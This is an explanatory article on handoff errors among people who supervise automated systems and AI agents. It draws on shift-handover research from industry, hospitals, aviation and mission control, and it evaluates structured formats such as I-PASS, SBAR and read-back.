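# Handoff errors in human review of automated systems and AI agents

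## What is a handoff error in the supervision of an automated system?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. The agent can change the company's customer database, but a person must approve each change first. One afternoon, a reviewer approves a change on the condition that the agent waits for the nightly backup to finish. When her shift ends at six, she tells the colleague taking over, "the agent's change is approved." He lets the agent proceed at once. The change damages some records, and the only backup of them is a day old.

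Her statement was true, and her judgement of the change was reasonable, since little would have been lost with a fresh backup. But she passed on the approval to her colleague without the condition, and he acted on what he heard.

Handoff errors occurred long before AI agents existed, and most research on them comes from control rooms and hospitals. *Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), cites two accidents from the 1980s. In 1983, workers at the Sellafield nuclear site accidentally discharged highly radioactive waste liquor into the sea after a failure of communication between shifts. The official inquiry into the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, found that a failure to pass on information at the change of shift was one of many causes.

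### The terms

A supervisor is a person responsible for watching an automated system and stepping in when needed. A reviewer is a supervisor who inspects, approves or rejects particular actions of an AI agent. Both people in the database example are reviewers.

A handoff ("handover" in British sources) is the transfer of information, responsibility or both from one person or team to another during continuing work. Medical writers often define it more narrowly. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* uses a definition by Cohen and colleagues in which health professionals exchange information about a patient while also transferring control of, or responsibility for, that patient. The broader definition suits the supervision of machines better, because information and responsibility are often transferred separately there. For example, an engineer may brief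 a reviewer but keep responsibility for the work, or a reviewer may take over a queue of pending approvals at midnight without any briefing.

The handoffs discussed here happen among the people who supervise an automated system, or from the system to one of those people when it reports to them. In AI policy, "handoff" has a separate meaning, which is delegating work or power to AI systems. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines "AI Handoff" as the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems.

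A relay is a single transfer of information from a sender to a receiver, and one handoff may contain several. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) describes a change of shift in space shuttle mission control in which the incoming controller for the shuttle's mechanical systems took part in five relays. He heard an update from the controller he was replacing, then from three incoming support staff, and then briefed the incoming flight director.

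A handoff error is a wrong action, or a failure to act, that follows when people lose, change or misread information or responsibility in a handoff. A garbled message becomes an error only if someone acts on it or fails to act because of it, and often nobody does. In *Safe Communication at Shift Handover*, a project at a British oil refinery, Adamson, Lardner and Miller (1995) cite studies in which people misunderstood one another at the change of shift and kept repairing the misunderstandings as they talked. A handoff can also remove existing errors, since the person arriving has a fresh view. Patterson and colleagues report that 8 of the 75 questions staff asked across 16 changes of shift in mission control served to detect errors ("Do you know that for sure?"), though this count does not show how many errors the questions caught.

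When the repair fails, the receiver may misunderstand the system's state, not know about an event whose effects have yet to appear, or drop work that the team had agreed to do. Patterson and colleagues also list a less obvious consequence, an unwarranted shift in goals, decisions or plans. In the database example, the plan changed from "after the backup" to "now" after six o'clock, although nobody had decided to change it.

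### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

The person who takes over in these cases supervises the process through a computer instead of running it by hand, an arrangement that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied as supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defines it as a situation in which a person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then tries to achieve them automatically. In the inner loop, a computer reads the process and adjusts it, many times a second if necessary. In the outer loop, a person reads the computer's displays and issues commands, as a pilot does when setting the autopilot to a new altitude.

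Sheridan gives the supervisor six functions: to plan, to teach the machine what to do, to monitor it, to discover when it has failed or finished, to intervene, and to learn from experience. He notes that distance, delay or limited bandwidth typically separates the computer the person uses from the computers that do the work. The supervisor therefore knows the process largely at second hand, and the next supervisor hears about it from her at third hand. Most of his diagrams show one operator, but handoff errors occur in what he calls a much more complex situation, where a second person may also give commands.

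In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the supervisor's job is harder than it looks. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may now control the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than average, after their own skill has declined. "Ironies of Automation" describes it as perhaps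 the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

She argues that people are also poor at monitoring. She cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Attention gets worse when the system has performed well for a long time, an effect now called automation complacency. Plant managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

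The remark in her paper that bears most directly on handoffs is that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. She argues that an experienced operator carries in his head a set of predictions and decisions worked out from the readings, and that this takes time to build. Someone called to an automated plant by an alarm has not had that time and must decide on minimal information.

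*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that draws on other people's studies, mostly of process operators and pilots, and contains no experiment of Bainbridge's own. She offers some of her points only as worries, for instance that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later generations would lack. She cites a simulator study of pilots by Ruffell-Smith for the claim that people under manual control often see the results of their actions within seconds and correct their own errors. She contrasts this with examples from Wiener and Curry, who wrote on flight-deck automation, of people making the same types of error in setting up and monitoring automatic equipment when they do not get adequate feedback. It follows that a misunderstanding caused by a wrong briefing should last longer in an automated plant, perhaps until the end of the shift,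 because a person who is only monitoring may miss the odd responses that a person at the controls would soon notice.

An out-of-procedure step is an action that departs from the written procedure or leaves out the record that the procedure requires. It isn't necessarily a mistake. Bainbridge points out that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill the gaps with intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats variability in human performance as an asset, without which few of the usual safety measures would work. An out-of-procedure step can still make a handoff difficult, because the next supervisor may know only the procedure and the record, and neither contains the step.

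### Four kinds of handoff error

In the opening example, the error is an omission, because the reviewer reports the approval but leaves out its condition. A notorious medical case also involved an omission. In 1995, surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient, Willie King. A clerk had recorded the wrong leg, and according to Patterson and colleagues, one contributing factor was that a nurse did not tell the next nurse about this mistake during their handoff.

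In a distortion, the item reaches the receiver in altered form. For example, an agent has tested its change on a sample of the records, but the outgoing reviewer says only that the agent has tested the change. Doctors face this problem when a colleague's spoken account of a case differs from the electronic record, one of the risks that *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes. Distortion is probably harder to notice than omission, because the altered item fills a gap that might otherwise prompt a question.

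An unstated assumption can do harm even when every word is accurate. For example, an outgoing reviewer says "undo it if it fails", meaning the last change, and her colleague undoes the whole day's work. Adamson and colleagues explain that this happens easily because the listener has to construct the meaning from the words and from what he already believes, although people talk about communication as if the words themselves carried the meaning. Two people can leave a great deal unsaid if they hold much the same mental model of the plant, for example because both are experienced and have worked several shifts running. Leaving things unsaid fails when the plant is behaving abnormally, when one of them has been away for a long time, or when one is a novice.

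Even agreement between the two people in a handoff is weak evidence that they are right. In December 2005, explosions and fires struck Buncefield, an oil storage depot in England, after a tank overfilled. *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013), co-written by a member of the investigation, Wilkinson, describes how the control room staff that night shared a mistaken picture of which pipeline was feeding which tank. Shift changes usually took about ten minutes, and the pipeline log had no agreed, well-structured section for the busiest pipeline. In some of the preceding handoffs, the same supervisor handed over the site and later received it back. This gives continuity, but it can also return a supervisor's own misunderstanding to him unchallenged.

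With lost ownership, nobody takes responsibility for the work, even though the facts may have been passed on correctly. For example, the outgoing reviewer thinks her colleague will watch the agent finish, while he thinks that whoever approved the change is watching it. *Tool: Handoff*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), names uncertainty about who is responsible, or about exactly when authority passes, as a major contributor to medical error. Some workplaces mark the transfer with a physical act. In the nuclear plants that Patterson and colleagues studied, the incoming operator took the outgoing operator's seat at the desk, and an ambulance dispatcher told them it was "almost insulting" to plug in one's headphones before the other person had handed over. Bainbridge warns that if people don't know which tasks the computer is handling and how, the same problems arise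 as in a team that has never divided up its responsibilities.

One accident may involve more than one of these. If the reviewer left out the backup condition because she assumed her colleague would read the approval form, the accident involved both an omission and an unstated assumption.

### Four routes

Handoffs between shifts have received the most study. The sender and receiver do the same job, usually with the same displays, and can often talk face to face. HSE divides the process into preparation by the outgoing staff, the exchange, and cross-checking by the incoming staff as they assume responsibility. Wilkinson and Lardner argue that shift change has received too much attention and that other communication on the same sites is equally critical.

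Information also passes from requester to approver. Hazardous industries formalise this with the permit-to-work, a written authorisation that a crew must obtain before starting a dangerous job. The approver may never see the equipment and have to decide from the requester's description. A reviewer who reads a developer's note on why an agent needs access to a database is in a similar position. Unlike a colleague going off shift, the requester wants a particular answer, so he has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to describe the job favourably.

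When a handoff is between organisations, the two sides may have no shared vocabulary or records. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* reports that patients from outside facilities commonly arrive with incomplete information. Contractors create the same problem in industry. Wilkinson and Lardner found that at Buncefield, key information about how the tank gauges were operated and maintained, including the work of specialist contractors, did not pass between the shifts and their managers.

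The remaining route is from machine to person, through alarms, displays, logs and, with AI agents, written summaries. A machine can mislead a person even when its instruments work correctly. Bainbridge describes automatic control that compensates for a developing failure, so that the readings stay steady until the trend is beyond control. The operator who then takes over is misled by accurate readings. He cannot question a gauge as the mission controllers questioned one another about whether they knew something for sure. A reviewer can ask an AI agent whether it is sure, but the answer comes from the same source as the claim she wants to check.

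## How does information get lost or changed when people relay it?

Suppose an engineer finds duplicate records in the company's customer database. She tells the afternoon reviewer, "I think the agent's import job is making them, but I've only looked at March." At six o'clock, the afternoon reviewer tells the evening reviewer that the import job is making duplicates. At midnight, the evening reviewer tells the night reviewer to keep the import job switched off. Each message is sensible, but the night reviewer doesn't know who found the problem, that she was unsure of the cause, or that she had looked at only one month of records. He therefore can't judge when it would be safe to switch the job back on.

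Messages change like this through ordinary habits of speaking and listening, starting with the sender's choice of what to leave out.

### What the sender leaves out

A sender knows far more than she has time to say, so she has to summarise, which means guessing what the receiver can manage without.

Her guess depends on what the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan call common ground, the knowledge that two people share and know they share. If two reviewers have each read the same warning, but neither knows that the other has, the warning is not yet common ground, and one of them should still mention it. In Clark and Brennan's account, people add to common ground as they talk. The listener gives some sign of having understood the speaker, such as a nod or a relevant question, before they move on, but a sender who leaves a note gets no such sign.

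Common ground makes short handoffs possible, but senders can easily overestimate it. In *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, Arora, a physician at the University of Chicago, describes an "egocentric heuristic", in which senders assume that receivers have the same information they do. Arora says the effect gets worse the better the two people know each other. Colleagues with similar mental models can safely leave out what they both already know, but they may be especially likely to leave out new information as well.

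People handing off work leave out important issues, even ones they have just dealt with. Sunnybrook's *Always Connect* describes a study in which Wong and other researchers observed 26 morning handoffs at two Toronto hospitals. Across 141 cases, the trainees who had been on call overnight failed to mention 40% of the clinically important issues and had written nothing in the patient's record about 86% of them. If both percentages refer to the same issues, the trainees neither mentioned nor wrote down at least a quarter of them.

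Some knowledge is also hard to summarize. A doctor who has treated a patient for a week has a sense of how the illness is developing, but shift handoffs can convey only a limited amount of it, as Phillips, Yuen and colleagues (2012) note in *Supplementing Cross-Cover Communication with the Patient Acuity Rating*. They studied a seven-point rating of how likely the patient is to deteriorate. A night doctor can learn from a high rating that she should worry about the patient, but not what her colleague saw.

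### Why the sender does not notice

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, tested how well senders judge what receivers have taken in. They studied interns (doctors in their first year of training) at a children's hospital in Chicago. At 11:30 each day, the intern finishing a long shift briefed the intern taking over, in a reserved room with senior trainees present. Immediately afterwards, the researchers asked the outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would list as the most important information about each patient, and the reasons for it. At one o'clock they asked the incoming intern for the actual list. Both could consult the written handoff during their interviews.

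The full paper, which Arora reprints, covers 72 patients. The outgoing interns expected their colleagues to name an average of 2.6 important items per patient, but the colleagues named 1.6. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern's top item was not the one the outgoing intern expected. For 40%, the incoming intern did not mention the expected top item at all.

When the outgoing intern had given a reason for an item, the incoming intern also failed to report that reason 60% of the time. Sometimes the incoming intern had a different reason in mind. One outgoing intern wanted a colleague to follow up with a case manager to make sure she had talked to the patient's own doctor, but the colleague thought the purpose was to make sure nothing was delaying the patient's discharge. The colleague might have called the case manager without asking whether she had talked to the doctor.

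Neither side seems to have noticed much wrong with the handoffs. On a scale of 1 to 10, the incoming interns rated the handoffs 8.3 on average and their own preparedness 8.8. The outgoing interns had guessed slightly lower for both. Interns also got no better at this over the year, as one would expect if they rarely found out that a colleague had misunderstood them. Chang and colleagues argue that a sender who overestimates the listener's understanding is less likely to check it. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist and co-author, said in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*, "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood".

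The 40% figure probably overstates how often the incoming intern lacked the information. The researchers compared interviews with the sender and receiver without checking them against a recording of the handoff, so they could not tell whether the sender had left an item out or the receiver had heard it and thought it minor. The study also covered only 19 pairs of interns at one hospital. But the gap between what senders expected and what receivers reported is hard to dismiss, especially since both had the written handoff available.

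The interns successfully conveyed 65% of tasks to be done and 69% of "if this happens, do that" instructions, but only 38% of background knowledge items. Chang and colleagues suggest that tasks and instructions seem more urgent to someone about to start a shift. That priority is reasonable for one night, but a supervisor needs the background to recognise when an instruction no longer makes sense.

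### How doubt and sources disappear

In the engineer's message, "I think" and "I've only looked at March" are background of this kind. They are easy to drop because "The import job is making duplicates" sounds complete without them, so the listener has no obvious gap to ask about.

The evidence on how relaying changes information comes more from observation than from measurement. The *Clinical Handover Literature Review*, prepared for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, describes a 2006 study in which Buus observed mental health nurses on two Danish wards. The written record often lacked information the nurses needed, and they were unsure whether their knowledge of patients was up to date. To save face, some spoke as if they already knew the answer or had seen it for themselves. Senior nurses sometimes answered from a general impression of the patient. In both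 cases, the speaker would sound more certain than they had reason to be, and the next nurse might take a second-hand report for a first-hand one.

Receivers can make this worse. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* uses the term "diagnosis momentum" for when the receiving doctor relies too heavily on the departing doctor's judgement. Doctors can then treat a tentative diagnosis as more certain with each handoff, although nobody has examined the patient again.

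When a claim is relayed without its source, people can also mistake repetition for independent confirmation. If the midnight reviewer hears from two colleagues that the import job is at fault, he may conclude that two people have investigated it, when both are repeating the engineer and adding no evidence to what she found in March. He could discover this only by asking each of them how they knew.

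Findings about handoffs have also changed when people relayed them. Chang's abstract reports that interns had not "successfully communicated" the most important item 60% of the time, a figure that counts every case in which the receiver did not rank that item first. In Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs*, Arora says the item "was not communicated 60% of the time", though her own summary elsewhere uses 40%. A reader of the magazine would reasonably suppose that the item had not arrived in any of those cases, even when the receiver had listed it second.

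*APSS Hand Off Communication*, from the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, says that poor handoffs contributed to nearly 80% of adverse events in one decade-long study. *Assessing Postoperative Handover Quality Among Nurses Across Surgical and Recovery Units* links poor nursing handoffs to "an estimated 80% of patients experiencing serious healthcare errors". If both figures come from the same original claim, as seems likely, someone has changed a share of adverse events into a share of patients. Neither figure is safe to use as a measure of harm without checking the original source.

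### Memory, notes and printed sheets

Even when the sender says everything necessary, the receiver has to remember it. In 2005, Pothier and colleagues ran a small simulation of nursing handoffs, which ACSQHC summarises. They made up 12 patients with 21 data points each (252 in all) and had the information relayed repeatedly by three methods. With speech alone, nothing was left after three relays. When the receivers took notes, 31% of the data was still correct after five relays. With a typed sheet containing all the information, the loss was minimal.

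EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports retention of 0 to 26% for speech alone, 31 to 58% with notes, and 96 to 100% with a printed sheet and a spoken report. It credits these figures to a chapter by Friesen and colleagues in the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008). They appear to be Pothier's results, since the lowest values for speech and notes match his, but EBSCO does not mention that they came from a simulation with imaginary patients.

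Two years later, Bhabra, Mackeith, Pothier and colleagues (2007) compared the same three methods in *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, again with 12 simulated patients. According to ACSQHC, the printed sheet preserved 99% of the information, and speech alone again did very badly.

These experiments were a severe test of memory. Few people could repeat 252 facts after hearing them once, and a nurse on a real ward can look at the patient or open the chart. The experimenters also counted every fact equally, whereas a nurse would try harder to remember an allergy than a date of admission. The results are therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much nurses forget in real handoffs.

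Senders should not simply say less, because passing on more key items does not seem to make receivers forget the others, at least in handoffs about a single patient. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* reports a trial of a structured handoff format. At the start of the trial, doctors remembered an average of 7.6 key items 15 minutes after a handoff. Across the trial, both doctors and nurses tended to remember more when the rescue crew had passed on more key items, with moderate correlations of about 0.4.

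Printed sheets preserve mistakes as well as facts. Bhabra and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on someone updating the sheet correctly. ACSQHC describes a 2007 study in which Arora and colleagues compared doctors' written handoffs with the medication lists in 165 patients' charts. They found discrepancies in 27% of the medication entries, and 63% of the original errors were still there after the first day.

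### Losses over several relays

Small losses add up when a message is relayed several times. Suppose that each relay preserves a share r of the items it receives, and that every item is equally likely to survive. After n relays, a share rⁿ of the original items remains. If r is 0.9, each handoff would look good on its own, but only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the items would remain after five relays.

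Pothier's results imply a value of r for each method. Keeping 31% after five relays requires an r of about 0.79. Speech alone left less than one item of 252 after three relays, so its r must be below 0.16. With the printed sheet, r is close to 1.

*The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* reports measurements from real operating rooms. Before the researchers introduced a checklist, circulating staff, who work outside the sterile area, omitted an average of 17.3% of the information when they handed over during surgery. That makes r about 0.83, which would leave 39% of the information after five relays, not far from the share retained by the simulated nurses who took notes.

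But omissions in those handoffs ranged from none to 76%, so a manager who knows only the average would not know which shifts to worry about. A chain that includes the worst handoff keeps at most 24% of the message, however careful everyone else is, unless someone recovers the missing information from elsewhere.

Losses also differ between items, which makes the simple model misleading. If half the items in a message always survive and the other half have an r of 0.8, the average for the first relay is still 0.9, but after five relays 66% of the message remains, instead of the 59% the simple model predicts. All of the loss is in the fragile half, of which only about a third is left.

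Chang's figures suggest that background knowledge is lost more easily than tasks. If the rates for one handoff applied at every relay, three relays would leave 27% of the tasks but only 5% of the background knowledge. Chang measured only single handoffs, so this is only an illustration, but it fits what happened to the engineer's message, which by midnight still included the instruction to keep the job switched off but not the reasons for it.

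Real handoffs can go better than the model predicts, because people recover lost information. Mission controllers question one another and doctors search the chart, although Arora notes that receivers spend a lot of time finding information that should have been in the handoff. Real handoffs can also go worse, because the model doesn't account for information that changes as it is relayed.

### Do poor handoffs harm patients?

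Most lost information does no serious damage. ACSQHC describes a 2007 study by Ye and colleagues of shift changes in three Australian emergency departments. Doctors had not received all the required information in 15.4% of cases. Patient care suffered in 30.3% of those cases, or about one in twenty overall, mainly through repeated assessments and delays in treatment. The researchers recorded no adverse medical events.

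A 1994 study by Petersen and colleagues, also in ACSQHC's review, provides stronger evidence of harm. Among 3,146 patients admitted to an American medical service over four months, the researchers identified 54 adverse events that staff could potentially have prevented. A doctor from another team was covering 26% of the patients who had these events at the time, compared with 12% of the control patients. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers found that the odds of a preventable event were about six times as high under a covering doctor. A covering doctor depends on a handoff but may also have more patients and less experience of each one, so even a perfect briefing might not have removed the difference.

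The largest dataset comes from *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* (Manias, Street and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 11,540 medication errors that staff at 16 Australian hospitals reported over 18 months. Errors that involved a handoff problem had 1.56 times the odds of being possibly or probably harmful (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.14). If 68% of the other errors were in that category, about 77% of those with a handoff problem would be.

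The study design used by Manias and colleagues cannot show that poor handoffs cause harm. Their data included only errors, so they could compare harmful errors with harmless ones. They had no records of handoffs after which nothing went wrong, so they could not say whether a poor handoff makes an error more likely.

Reporting was also voluntary, and doctors submitted fewer than 2% of the reports although they were responsible for about 22% of the errors. If staff tend to report a handoff problem only when a patient has suffered, handoff problems and harm will appear linked in the reports even if one does not cause the other. Hindsight could have a similar effect, since a nurse who knows that a patient came to harm has more reason to search the previous shift for an explanation.

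Severity of illness may also explain part of the association. Very sick patients tend to have more people involved in their care and are easier to harm. The factors the researchers list adjusting for include age and moves between care settings, but not how ill the patient was. They also defined harm broadly. In about 90% of the "harmful" errors, staff had to monitor the patient or intervene to confirm that no harm had occurred.

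Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing handoffs before anyone knows what will follow. Drach-Zahavy and Hadid (2015), in *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care*, observed 200 nursing handoffs and looked for treatment errors in the next shift. Documentation was missing from nearly half of the patients' files, and 23% of cases had dosage discrepancies. Their design removes the reporter's hindsight, but a ward with poor handoffs may also be short of staff, which could cause dosage errors on its own. To separate the effects of handoffs and staffing, researchers would have to change how staff hand over and leave the rest of the ward as it was.

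## Do structured handoffs and read-back reduce errors?

In a study that began in 2011, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014) trained residents (doctors in specialist training) on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada to use a new handoff format called I-PASS. Each letter stands for something the outgoing and incoming doctors cover for every patient.

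### The I-PASS format

Suppose a resident is handing over a six-year-old boy with asthma. She begins with illness severity (I), saying whether he is stable, unstable or a "watcher" (a patient who might get worse). The receiver then knows how closely to listen to the rest.

The patient summary (P) comes next. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* divides it into a summary statement, the events that led to admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the plan. The action list (A) gives the tasks for the coming shift, such as checking the boy's oxygen level at ten o'clock. If there is nothing to do, the sender says so, because silence could mean that she forgot.

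The first S stands for situation awareness and contingency planning, where the sender says what might go wrong and what to do about it. For example, the sender might tell the receiver to call intensive care if the boy needs his inhaler more than once every two hours. The second S stands for synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points and asks questions.

Two of these parts address weaknesses that Chang and colleagues found among interns. The summary has a place for background knowledge, and the synthesis lets the sender hear what her colleague has understood. But none of the parts prompts the sender to say how she knows something or how sure she is, so the engineer who had looked only at March could follow the format without saying so.

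### What happened in the nine hospitals

Starmer and colleagues introduced a list of headings as part of a much larger program. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. The hospitals built the format into their handoff documents and promoted it with posters and a logo.

At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. A research nurse reviewed all the medical records on the ward five days a week, along with incident reports and daily surveys of the residents. Two doctors then judged whether each incident was an error and whether it had caused harm, without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme.

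Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The hospitals adopted the programme in three staggered waves, which makes it less likely that a single outside event caused the whole improvement. But no comparison group carried on as usual over the same months, so other safety efforts may have contributed. The research nurses also knew which period they were in and might have searched less thoroughly after the programme. If they had, they should probably also have recorded fewer unpreventable injuries, which better handoffs should not affect. That rate hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), although such injuries were rare enough that a modest change would be hard to detect.

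The results also varied widely between hospitals. Handoffs improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. At the other eight combined, they fell from 21.4 to 17.8, or about 17%, so one hospital accounts for much of the overall reduction.

Medication errors made up about half of all errors at the start, and their rate did not change significantly. This is plausible if many of them happen outside handoffs, such as when a doctor writes a prescription or a nurse measures a dose. More surprisingly, the researchers counted 43 errors in taking patients' histories and examining them before the programme and none afterwards. A better handoff seems unlikely to eliminate those errors entirely, and a change in how people recorded or classified them might explain part of the drop.

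I think the study is good evidence that the whole programme reduced errors, but weaker evidence that the handoff format itself did. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts mattered most. A hospital that adopts only the five-letter mnemonic, without the training and observation, should not expect a 23% reduction in errors.

### Later studies of I-PASS, and SBAR

Starmer and other researchers later introduced I-PASS in a larger and more varied group of hospitals, including community hospitals and adult wards. Residents reported fewer harmful handoff-related events after adopting it, which makes it less likely that I-PASS works only on children's wards. But the result relies on self-reports, and residents may judge their own handoffs more kindly just after a campaign about handoffs.

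Other teams have found it easier to improve handoffs than to show that patients benefit. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eighteen months after the I-PASS programme began, eight of the nine handoff elements tracked had improved, but readmissions and urinary tract infections did not change significantly. Many other things affect those outcomes, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

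Staff also have to keep using the format after the campaign ends. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises the open question of whether experienced doctors will also keep to the format.

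SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is an older and shorter format that hospitals borrowed from the US Navy. A nurse phoning a doctor at night might say that a patient's blood pressure is falling, he had surgery that morning, she thinks he is bleeding, and she wants the doctor to come now. The recommendation matters most here, because without it a junior person might describe a problem and hope the senior person draws the right conclusion.

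The evidence for SBAR is weaker than for I-PASS. A 2018 review by Müller and colleagues found few studies. Most compared one period with another, and the studies measured different outcomes. The reviewers considered the evidence most encouraging for telephone calls. That fits SBAR's design, which helps someone make a single request, whereas a person taking over a ward needs to know about many patients who may need nothing yet.

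### Read-back and three-part communication

In I-PASS, the receiver summarises the handoff. Air traffic control uses a stricter version called read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. For example, when a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude, the pilot repeats the altitude and the controller listens for any difference.

Nuclear plants use much the same procedure for instructions and call it three-part communication. For example, a control room operator tells a colleague by radio to close a particular valve. The colleague repeats the instruction and closes the valve only after the operator confirms that he has it right. Plants commonly let the receiver put the instruction in his own words, which shows whether he has understood it, but expect him to repeat valve numbers and readings exactly.

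Read-back catches errors only if the sender listens to it. In February 1989, a controller cleared a Flying Tiger Line cargo aircraft approaching Kuala Lumpur to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew apparently took "two" for "to" and read back "four zero zero". The controller did not correct them, and the aircraft flew into a hillside, killing all four people on board.

Controllers call this a hearback error. The sender can miss a wrong read-back because she expects to hear what she said, and she may already be thinking about the next aircraft. Suppose a receiver mishears one message in 100, and the sender catches nine out of ten wrong read-backs. One message in 1,000 will still be misunderstood, and both people will be more confident than if they had skipped the check. The rate could be higher for messages that sound alike, since the similarity that misled the receiver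 can also mislead the sender.

Some direct evidence from hospitals suggests that read-back catches mistakes. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had laboratory staff ask people to repeat results given by telephone, and found mistakes in a few percent of calls, which the staff could correct at once. They could count only the mistakes that someone noticed, so the study does not show how many went unnoticed. Read-back became more common at all nine I-PASS hospitals, but it was introduced together with the rest of the programme, so its separate effect cannot be isolated.

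Even a perfect read-back shows only that the receiver heard what the sender said. If the outgoing reviewer in the database example says "the agent's change is approved", her colleague can repeat it word for word and she will confirm it, although neither of them has mentioned the backup. To catch the omission, he would have to ask whether the approval had any conditions.

### What mission controllers and nuclear operators do

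Hospitals often look to other dangerous industries for better handoff methods. Patterson and colleagues listed 21 handoff strategies and looked for them in notes from earlier observations of space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. They found all of them except read-back and covering topics in the same order every time.

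Staff in these places relied more on letting the incoming person see the system directly. At the nuclear plants, the incoming operator would "walk the board", checking the displays and alarms on the control panels. In all four settings, the incoming person also read recent log entries, usually before the briefing. The two could then talk mainly about what the displays did not show. Ambulance dispatchers didn't normally tell each other where the ambulances were, because a map showed their positions. They did mention an ambulance whose position was wrong on the map, or one with a broken stretcher.

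Outgoing mission controllers also explained the reasons for their decisions. In one handoff, the outgoing controller said he wanted a leaking power unit switched off before the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, so that nobody would have to depend on it. A task list would have included only the instruction to switch the unit off. Because the incoming controller also knew the reason, he could defend the decision if someone reopened it during the next shift.

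Several other strategies gave people a chance to catch a misunderstanding after the briefing. In mission control, the two shifts overlapped by an hour, so the outgoing controller could watch his replacement start work. He also heard the replacement brief the flight director and could correct any mistakes. Controllers sometimes delayed the transfer. One outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours because nobody had yet worked out what was wrong with a power unit.

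Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of these strategies prevents errors. They based part of their list on earlier research in mission control, which used all 19 strategies, while the nuclear plants used 14. The original observers collected their notes for other purposes and could have overlooked an occasional read-back. The study also doesn't show that these industries do without read-back. Nuclear operators can read back an instruction about a valve and still take over a shift through conversation, since repeating a ten-minute briefing in full would take another ten minutes.

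### Would fewer handoffs be safer?

If each handoff loses information, the simplest remedy would be to have fewer of them, but that means longer shifts and more tired staff. Patterson argued for keeping the shorter shifts, saying in Ohio State University's *strategies could make for safer shift changes at hospitals* that "you need new techniques to do the changeover better".

Surgery allows a comparison of patients with and without a handoff, because the anaesthetist changes partway through some operations but not most. Jones, an anaesthetist in Ontario, said in Lawson Health Research Institute's *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes* that anaesthetists had generally assumed these changes were "care neutral". In 2018, he and his colleagues published an analysis of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in the province, 5,941 of whom had a complete change of anaesthetist.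 Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a handoff had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

Operations with a handoff were longer than the rest (a median of 275 minutes, against 180) and more often urgent. After adjusting for these and other recorded differences, Jones and colleagues estimated that bad outcomes followed 36% of operations with a handoff and 29% of those without. If handoffs caused the remaining gap, every 15 handoffs would lead to one more bad outcome.

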